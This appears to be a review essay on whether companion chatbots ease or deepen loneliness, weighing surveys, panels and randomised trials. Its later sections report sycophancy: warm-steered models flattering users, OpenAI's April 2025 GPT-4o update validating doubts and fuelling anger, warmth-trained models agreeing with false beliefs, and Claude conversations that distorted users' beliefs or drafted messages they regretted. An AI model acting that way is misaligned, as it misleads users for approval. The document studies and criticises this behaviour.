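An app can't reliably rule out later companionship use because someone gave a different reason at sign-up. Suppose an app had flagged the 173 continuing users who described a companion at the first survey and never asked anyone again. On the rough estimate above, it would have missed about 74 of the 217 users who described one a year later. It would also have left the flag on about 30 people who no longer did.

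The obvious remedy is to ask users for their reasons again, which takes little effort. Two surveys a year apart can't show how often to ask, and a fixed schedule might miss when someone's use changes. Shi and colleagues propose that chatbots notify users when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. A developer could also ask what the person wants at that moment, though a question during a painful conversation could be unwelcome. Petra's app might wait until the next day and ask whether she'd like the captain to stay in character when she talks about her manager.

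Her new answer would help the app respond to what she wants now. It would be a much weaker guide to how she is doing, because even companionship measured at the same time as wellbeing had a coefficient of only −0.06 in the follow-up. A developer would have to ask Petra separately whether she was lonelier than in March.

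## Whether companionship use makes people lonelier

Petra's higher loneliness score in September could be due to selection, the captain, or both. Both could apply because someone who talks to a chatbot when nobody is around may then make less effort to see people.

How a developer should interpret a user's wish for company depends on whether lonely people seek out companion chatbots or the chatbots make people lonelier. If lonely people seek them out, the user may have been struggling anyway, and the chatbot might even help. If chatbots make people lonelier, giving the user what they asked for would do harm.

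### Two explanations for one survey result

In a French survey by CRÉDOC, a research centre that studies living conditions, 40% of people who used AI as someone to talk to said they always or often felt alone, compared with 18% of everyone else. This gap could arise even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, though CRÉDOC takes it as a sign that talking to these machines doesn't relieve distress.

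Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are often lonely. Of these, 40 start talking to a chatbot, as do 60 of the other 800, and it doesn't make anyone more or less lonely. A survey would find that 40% of users are often lonely, compared with about 18% of non-users (160 of 900).

Now suppose that only 180 people are lonely at first and that loneliness has no influence on who starts using a chatbot. Of the 100 users, 18 are already lonely, and the chatbot makes another 22 lonely. The survey would again find that 40% of users and 18% of everyone else are lonely, but this time the chatbot causes the whole gap. We can't tell from one survey whether the gap arose this way or, as in the first town, entirely because lonely people were more likely to start using a chatbot.

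For selection to explain the link between loneliness and chatbot use, lonely people would have to be about 2.7 times as likely as others to take up a chatbot, which is realistic. CRÉDOC also asked about five complaints, including insomnia, nervousness, depression and back pain. Among people with four or five of them, 17% used AI as someone to talk to, compared with 6% of people with none. Chatbots probably didn't cause the back pain, though they might have caused some of the nervousness.

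In other studies, the correlation disappears or reverses. Among the 404 regular companion users surveyed by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. Among those users, though, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier.

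### Following the same people for a year

Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. This is the study behind the earlier PsyPost report that loneliness may lead people to chatbots.

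The PsyPost article *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the study's four surveys and 979 answered all four. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, such as for companionship or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use.

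A panel like this can separate the two directions because it shows whether one thing predicts a later change in the other. In the simplest version, researchers estimate two equations:

- later isolation = *a* × earlier isolation + *b* × earlier chatbot use
- later chatbot use = *c* × earlier chatbot use + *d* × earlier isolation

The first equation accounts for how isolated people already were, since isolated people may use chatbots more. A positive *b* therefore means that, among people who were equally isolated in March, the heavier users were more isolated in July. Similarly, *d* shows whether isolation predicts a later rise in use. More elaborate versions compare each person with their own average, which removes lasting differences between people, such as shyness.

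Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people whose use had increased felt more isolated at the next survey. Folk and Dunn also used a broader and more stable measure of social connection. On this measure, feeling less connected again predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection.

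The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger, because it appears on both measures, while the evidence that use leads to loneliness depends on one question. People may come to feel more isolated without their relationships changing, which would explain why the measures differ. A measure that changes little over time also leaves less change for chatbot use to predict. The result could also be due to chance, since two independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist have about a 10% chance of producing at least one significant result. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

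Even a clear result in both directions could have another cause. Suppose someone's marriage slowly goes wrong. In spring they start talking to a chatbot after arguments, and by autumn they are sleeping in the spare room and feel cut off from everyone. The chatbot use came before the loneliness, but the failing marriage could have caused both.

Folk and Dunn asked about major events, such as moving, becoming a parent or breaking up. Hedrih reports that none of these events predicted more chatbot use. Breakups did predict lower connection four months later. This counts against the most obvious common causes of chatbot use and loneliness, though a questionnaire about events would miss a marriage that was getting worse without ending.

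The panel also can't show the order of changes that happen within the four months between surveys, such as when a bad week leads to more chatbot use and the extra use leads to a worse week. It still gives a clearer sequence than *Living with AI Companions*, which had only two surveys.

### What the MIT and OpenAI trial assigned at random

A randomised trial can account for unmeasured causes, but only when estimating the effects of what the researchers assign. The 28-day, 981-person ChatGPT trial mentioned earlier is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence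 and problematic use.

The study detected no significant effects of these assignments on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The account above comes from the revised paper. The March 2025 version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, was more favourable to some kinds of use, which it said "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness". 404 Media still quoted that line in 2026 when covering a newer trial. Anyone who cites the earlier trial as proof that some way of talking to ChatGPT eases loneliness is relying on a result that the revision no longer supports.

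The revised result doesn't mean ChatGPT is harmless either, because the researchers compared different ways of using it and had no group that went without it. If a month of ChatGPT had made all 981 people lonelier by the same amount, the groups would still have looked the same.

The finding about heavier use is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic but let participants choose how long to talk. If lonely people in every group talk for 20 minutes a day and contented people for five, heavy users will be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness.

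Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would help, but wouldn't fully solve this problem. A participant whose flatmate moves out in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and also end the month lonelier. Selection would produce the same pattern in every group, so the fact that it held in all of them doesn't confirm that heavy use made people lonelier. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign it, perhaps by asking some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for half an hour.

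### Relief after 15 minutes

The best evidence that companion chatbots help comes from much shorter studies. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured how lonely people felt just before and after 15 minutes of a randomly assigned activity. Participants talked to a chatbot, talked to another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. The researchers told a further group that the chatbot was human and analysed only those who believed it.

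| Activity | People | Loneliness before (0–100) | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot clearly did better than doing nothing, but that comparison favors the chatbot, because 15 minutes of enforced boredom made people lonelier. De Freitas and colleagues also say that it beat watching YouTube, but chance could explain that difference in this sample. The chatbot's improvement was 3.7 points larger, and the published statistics imply a standard error of about 2.4.

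People who thought the chatbot was human improved the most, but they were no longer a random group. About 63% of those assigned to this condition realized they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers dropped them. Those who remained may have been more trusting, and they started out lonelier, which left them more room to improve.

The analysis also excluded the 305 of 601 recruits who failed comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question. The results held when the researchers included them.

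Before starting, participants predicted how lonely and disconnected they would feel afterwards. Those about to use the chatbot expected a score of 43.6 and ended up at 34.5, so they underestimated the relief by about nine points. People also underestimated the relief from YouTube, by about eight points, so the finding is not peculiar to AI, although it is often presented that way. Their predictions about talking to a person were more accurate.

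Someone who doesn't expect a chatbot to ease their loneliness is unlikely to name loneliness as their reason for trying one. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people how they coped with loneliness, nobody mentioned AI companions. The reasons people give can therefore leave out benefits as well as risks. A person who downloads an app out of curiosity may get comfort they weren't looking for.

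In a second experiment, people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week while a control group did not. De Freitas and colleagues report that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". But of the roughly 400 people planned for each group, 92 left the chatbot group and 58 left the control group. Anyone who missed a day could not continue. If the people who left were the ones who found the chats unhelpful, the result would overstate the benefit.

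### Trials lasting two to four weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and checked screenshots to make sure they did. The 155 people who finished the study took part on an average of 6.6 days a week. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, measured with a 20-item scale, or on a scale of social health covering things such as belonging to a community.

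Participants' own accounts were more positive. The more humanlike they thought Replika was, the more they said it had helped their relationships with family and friends, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.71. But seeing Replika as humanlike was not significantly related to their social health scores. The scale may not have been sensitive enough to detect improvements they had noticed, or they may have credited Replika with improvements that hadn't happened.

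In a 2026 trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly paired fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

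The largest trial also has the most worrying results. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the sample was 12,365 people and that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family in person.

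This study tests causation in a way the MIT and OpenAI trial couldn't, because the researchers assigned the conversations and compared them with ordinary life. The dinners are especially useful evidence because mood can affect how people answer a question about loneliness, but people are less likely to misremember whether they ate with someone the night before.

The cause of the change is less clear. The trial's pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), sets out competing possibilities. AI conversations might help people work through their feelings or encourage them to dwell on problems, and might support their relationships or replace them. The chatbot might also take the user's side in a quarrel, making it harder to resolve. The results fit dwelling on problems and replacing relationships better than the hopeful alternatives.

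The study's instructions asked people to discuss their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns every day for four weeks. Anyone who spent that long examining their worries might feel worse, with or without AI. A control group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would have separated the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the assignment. The researchers did not see the conversations and relied on participants to say how often they had followed the instructions.

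A trial this large can detect very small effects, so a statistically clear result may still be small. The plan assumed that about 8,000 people would finish, enough to detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations. If loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, a change of that size would be 0.15 points.

### Replika users on Reddit

None of these trials lasted longer than a month. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used Reddit posts to follow people from a year before they first posted in a Replika forum to a year after. They identified 3,451 Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and compared them with Reddit users who discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT, discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, or didn't post about AI assistants at all.

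The researchers matched Replika users with similar people in the other groups, then used difference-in-differences to compare how each group changed. Suppose Replika users go from 20 lonely posts per thousand to 30, while the matched users go from 20 to 24. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, six posts per thousand. This method removes differences between the groups that were there all along, as well as changes that affected everyone, such as a gloomy winter.

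Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief after joining the forum. Their language also showed more loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking. These outcomes are more serious than a slight change on a questionnaire, and the study's year-long follow-up is a strength.

The main difficulty is that people don't start using a companion at a random moment. The method assumes that, without the app, Replika users would have changed in the same way as their matches. But someone whose partner has just died might look similar to a matched user over the previous year, then download Replika and write about grief and loneliness for months. The increase in grief makes this explanation hard to dismiss. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase one post from someone who had been losing friends and wanted to know whether Replika could help.

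Reddit posts are also an indirect measure of how people feel. A person who joins a forum where members discuss loneliness may write about it more without being lonelier. The researchers also treated each person's first forum post as the start of their Replika use, but some people will already have been using the app for months. Any help or harm it did them in that time would have been counted as happening before they started.

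### Which disagreements the designs explain

| Study | Length | Who took part | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 15 minutes | 227 online workers in the analysis | A person, YouTube or doing nothing | Fell right after the chat |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily chats | 7 days | Online participants, about 400 planned per group | No chatbot | Fell |
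| UBC | 2 weeks | 296 new university students | A student peer or a one-sentence journal | No better than a journal, worse than a peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | 183 American-style panel recruits | Word games | No detectable effect |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 981 ChatGPT users | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No detectable effect of voice or topic |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | 12,365 French adults | Life as usual | Rose |
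| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | 2,149 adults in four countries | Earlier answers from the same people | Rose after use on one measure of two |
| Yuan and colleagues | A year before and after | 3,451 Replika users on Reddit | Matched Reddit users | Lonely language rose |

Much of the contrast between the hopeful results and the rest comes from when the effects were measured. PsyPost reports that in the British Columbia trial, students' negative mood eased immediately after they used the chatbot, but they were no less lonely at the end of the two weeks.

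Suppose Petra talks to a companion chatbot every evening, and each chat lowers her loneliness score from 40 to 33, but by the next evening it is back at 40. A researcher who measures her loneliness before and after each chat will find relief every time, while one who measures it once a month will find no change. If the chats also replace phone calls to friends, her score before each chat could gradually rise to 45, even though each chat still lowers it by seven points.

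Sample size can explain why Guingrich and Graziano found no effect and the French researchers found harm. With 155 people split between two groups, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. If Replika had raised loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, their trial would have had about a one in ten chance of detecting it. Their result is good evidence against a large average effect in either direction over three weeks, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

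The two comparisons with human conversation are also more compatible than they first appear. A chatbot was about as good as a stranger for 15 minutes, but a fellow student was better than a chatbot over two weeks. An online worker will probably never hear from the stranger again, whereas two new students at the same university might become friends.

The week of daily chats that reduced loneliness is harder to reconcile with the month that increased it. Both trials compared daily AI conversations with no assigned conversations. De Freitas and colleagues found that feeling heard helped explain the reduction, and perhaps a companion designed to be caring makes people feel more heard than the ordinary tools most French participants could choose. Alternatively, the benefit may fade after the first week, or the instruction to discuss personal concerns may have made people lonelier. No trial here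 has varied these factors one at a time.

### People who want a companion

Nearly everyone in the randomised trials talked to a chatbot because a researcher asked them to. The people developers worry about chose to talk to one, and they may respond differently. Someone who wants company might get more comfort from a companion than a paid volunteer does, or become more attached to it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This is reassuring about paid volunteers, but less so about people who download a companion at a low point in their lives.

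Studies of people who chose companions, such as the panel and the Reddit analysis, can't fully rule out selection. Researchers could test this better by recruiting people who already talk to a companion most days and paying a random half to stop for a month. The companion had probably been doing harm if those people became less lonely and saw more of their friends, and probably helping if they became lonelier and still stayed home. The researchers would need to keep measuring after the first few days, since people may miss a chatbot at first even if they are better off without it.

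For now, a wish for company is better evidence that someone is already lonely than that a chatbot will make them lonelier. It isn't strong evidence of existing loneliness either, since 60% of the people in CRÉDOC's survey who used AI as someone to talk to did not often feel alone. People who aren't looking for company can also be at risk. The French trial recruited from a general online panel, not from people looking for a companion, and daily personal conversations still made the average participant lonelier.

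Using a companion chatbot may also partly cause the wish for company. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment. The Replika and word-game groups did not differ on the first day, but after a week the Replika group averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks and had gone by the end of the third. If a larger trial finds the same, new users' answers when an app asks them after a week whether they want company will partly reflect the app's own effect on them.

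## Liking, wanting and approval in the moment

Guingrich and Graziano's trial found tentative evidence that using Replika for a week made people want company more. If an app creates part of the desire it satisfies, satisfying that desire may leave people no better off. This is a problem for the premise that people benefit from getting what they came for.

Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when someone picks up their phone for the fiftieth time that day without expecting to enjoy it. Neither guarantees that an app is good for the person using it.

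### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two trials with 3,534 British adults to see how liking and wanting change over a month. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users.

While a language model works on a reply, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained on thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, to find a pattern that made relationship-seeking replies more likely when added to those numbers and less likely when subtracted. They could add or subtract the pattern at half or full strength, or leave the model alone, which gave them five settings. At the warm end, the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, talked about itself and showed investment in the user,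 while at the cold end it was formal and impersonal.

Instructing the model to be warm would have been easier than steering it, but users can override an instruction by asking for a different style. When the researchers simulated such requests, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered model's style was also easy for users to change, so the main results compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

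Turning up the warmth dial also raised the model's score on a test of flattery and undue agreement, from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest, over a slightly wider range of settings than the trials used. People may therefore have liked the warm versions partly because those versions agreed with them more.

The longer trial enrolled 2,028 people, who each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most outcomes. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

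### What changed over four weeks

After each conversation, people rated how engaging the AI was from 0 to 100. In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points.

Ratings of the warm and cold versions of the AI moved closer together over the month, slightly more because people grew to like the cold versions than because they tired of the warm ones. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points over the month, while ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points. People still found the warm versions more engaging at the end.

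Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Every Friday, people rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this sadness separation distress and use the ratings as their main measure of wanting.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points higher on average | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
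| How helpful it was | No detectable difference | No detectable change in the difference |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher on average | Fell in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Separation distress | 6.0 points higher on average | Rose in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher at the end | Measured only at the start and end |

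The decline in feeling understood is the most troubling of these results. Excitement usually fades in human friendships too, but friends tend to understand each other better over time. These participants felt a little less understood each week, even as they became sadder about stopping.

The rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, which weakens it as evidence. On earlier Fridays, people knew they would talk to the AI again on Monday, but on the last Friday they were about to lose it for good, so someone whose attachment hadn't changed might still have given a higher rating. People can also be sad that something is ending without wanting more of it, as when they are sorry that a television series has finished but don't look for another one.

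The question about seeking AI companionship in future comes closer to measuring wanting, and its result is harder to dismiss. The 5.8-point difference adjusts for how keen people were at the start, and the researchers assigned the warm and cold versions at random. In the single-session trial, they found no detectable difference a month later. A few weeks of regular contact with a warm chatbot therefore seems to increase people's desire for AI companionship.

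The warm versions also moved people's ratings about 14 points towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and this shift was already present after the first week. Whether users describe a chatbot as a friend in a survey therefore depends partly on how warm its developer chose to make it.

People's behavior at the end fits this pattern less well. The researchers told them that the servers would shut down, then let them say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without earning them more. Forty-four percent said goodbye, but overall the warm versions did not get detectably more goodbyes than the cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

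The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. The researchers describe this as people being twice as likely to say goodbye, but if 44% did so after a month, the odds ratio implies that about 28% did after one session. That difference is still clear. However, people were not randomly assigned to the two trials, and those who signed up for four weeks of daily sessions may have been fonder of chatbots to begin with.

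### People who wanted the AI more but liked it less

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals, sorting people by whether their liking and their separation distress rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% | 59.0% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% | 41.1% |
| Total | 68.2% | 31.9% | 100% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% who came to want the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. But wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so about 28% would fall into both groups even if the two changes were unrelated. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

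The sorting also used only the direction of each change, so even very small drops in liking and rises in sadness were enough to count. The final-week effect probably caused many people to be counted as having rising wanting. The 23.0% includes people who spent the month debating policy with the coldest version of the AI.

The comparison between warm and cold versions is much better evidence, because both groups faced the same final week. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version rather than a cold one, one extra person came to want the AI more and like it less. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people showed this pattern with a warm version and 21% with a cold one. So most of those who showed it with a warm version would probably have done so with a cold one too.

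The increase was larger when warmth and personal topics went together, as they usually do in a companion app. About 27% of people who discussed personal topics with a warm version showed the pattern, compared with 18% of those who discussed policy with a cold version, or one extra case for every 11 people. A difference of that size would affect many people if it held for a popular app. It would hurt them if the pattern led to something worse than mild sadness, but a month is too short to find out whether it does.

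"Dependency" is also a word to use carefully. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that these bonds can be meaningful, but that the studies do not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

### No measurable gain in wellbeing

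Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. People who had talked to warm versions did no better or worse than people who had talked to cold ones, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health.

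The margins of error for these estimates run from −0.05 to 0.05 for emotional health and from −0.02 to 0.10 for social health. They all but rule out an average effect of warmth larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Warm versions did improve people's mood right after a conversation, by about 2.5 points, but this benefit also shrank over the weeks.

The topic made a small difference. People who discussed personal matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, so this isn't the harm Fréget and colleagues found in France. People who debated policy seem to have gained slightly compared with the single-session group, by 0.09 standard deviations, though that comparison was not randomised. The published margin of error for the gain, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't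 centred on 0.09, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

People can therefore prefer a chatbot, feel better understood by it and come to want chatbot company more without any measurable improvement in their lives, so it is risky to infer benefit from liking or wanting. But the results aren't evidence that warmth is harmful, and twenty pleasant conversations may be worth having for their own sake.

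The trials also leave the premise about benefit partly untested, because nobody in them had come for company. Participants followed a routine that the researchers set and paid for. Someone who downloads Replika after a divorce might get much more from a warm chatbot than the average British adult does, or become much more attached to it. Ten minutes a day also leaves plenty of time for friends, so the chatbot had little chance to displace them. Even using a chatbot for practical purposes may harm people's social lives. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT users, most of whom used AI mainly for productivity, became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks.

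### Moderate warmth had the strongest pull

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship were all highest at the half-strength warm setting. Full strength put people off, perhaps because it seemed strange for a chatbot they had just met to claim deep feelings.

A company that tuned its chatbot's personality to get the highest user ratings would therefore end up near the setting that makes users most attached. Users' dislike of gushing chatbots protects them only from the crudest designs. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased. The typical 2025 model was slightly closer to the half-strength warm model than to the unsteered one.

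### What users reward with a thumbs-up

Outside a trial, the closest thing to a measure of liking is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that some users give. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested whether people give good ratings to conversations that might harm them. They looked for three kinds of risk in conversations with Claude:

- The user might come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a conspiracy theory.
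- The user might adopt Claude's value judgements in place of their own, for example by letting it decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- The user might act against their own values, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote.

The researchers call this disempowerment potential, which doesn't mean that harm occurred. A doctor also has much influence over what patients believe and do, and usually uses it well.

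Claude classified about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%.

The researchers took the ratings from a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations on which users had given feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and the pattern was similar across subjects.

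These users usually got what they asked for. They asked questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", or told Claude to write a message for them, and seldom objected to the answer, though some later regretted it. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or helped write, and many then said things like "it wasn't me". Nobody in these cases had misreported a motive, because they did want the message when they asked for it and only later regretted sending it.

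Users' ratings were below average when they seemed to have acted on distorted values or advice, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. People may well notice bad advice eventually and not notice false beliefs, but the way the researchers identified these cases exaggerates the contrast. They often recognised distorted actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. They recognised false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which people tend to make when they are pleased.

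The result for value judgements may also be based on very few cases. The researchers found no clear examples of users acting on distorted values in the 1.5 million conversations from December, so the smaller collection of ratings can't have contained many.

The raters were also self-selected. Most people never press either button, and those who do have probably had an unusually good or bad experience. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so someone might have approved of Claude's patience but not of its verdict on their husband. The researchers also didn't know how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The ratings show that users often don't object to these conversations, but not that they prefer them to more careful ones.

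Signs that a distortion had occurred were also rare, and the researchers could not confirm them. About 1 in 5,600 of the December conversations showed signs that someone had acted against their values, and about 1 in 2,100 showed signs that someone had adopted false beliefs. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never go back and tell the chatbot.

### The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

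Ratings like these matter most when companies train models on them. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by having it write responses, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, it couldn't say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

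Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and none of the company's launch checks measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of those users' response, finished the rollout on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help in some cases, because people who regret sending a message would have time to say so. The UK trials suggest that the advantage of a warm personality would also shrink, but a company that waited until the twentieth session to ask which chatbot was more engaging would still choose the warm one. And someone who has adopted a false belief could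 remain satisfied for years.

The episode is old for this field, and Anthropic says flattery has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Companies also don't have to train directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Many use a preference model, a separate model that learns to predict which replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model choose the best.

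The replies the preference model chose were disempowering about as often as replies in general. So it didn't share the apparent bias of the thumbs ratings, but it didn't reduce the behaviour either. The model that judged which replies were disempowering was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect. On this evidence, a developer who wants a chatbot to help people make up their own minds will have to train it specifically to do that.

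### Warmth can make a model less accurate

OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o made it flatter users as a side effect, and making a model friendlier may do the same. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models on about 3,700 chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

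Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, from starting rates of 4% to 35%. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four tests range from 4.9 to 8.6, so the abstract's figures presumably describe particular models or conditions.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the researchers' example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

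The training process itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these were about as accurate as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

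No users took part in these tests, so they can't show that anyone was misled. The questions had clear right answers, unlike most of what people discuss with a companion, and messages that combine sadness with a factual error may be rare. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have this effect. A company could train a model on examples of people who are both kind and honest, such as good therapists.

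Still, the results describe how users could be harmed by getting what they came for. Suppose Petra tells her companion chatbot, which plays a ship's captain, that she is miserable and that her manager is trying to get rid of her. She wants comfort, and a warm captain comforts her by agreeing. She would notice the comfort straight away but might not find out for months, if ever, that she was wrong about her manager, so her rating that evening would reflect only the comfort.

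### What users' own accounts can establish

Many users say that a companion has helped them, sometimes enormously. The best-known collection of such accounts is in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024). In late 2021, the researchers surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month, asking open questions about their lives and their experience of the app. They sorted the answers into four kinds of outcome, and 63.3% of the students reported at least one.

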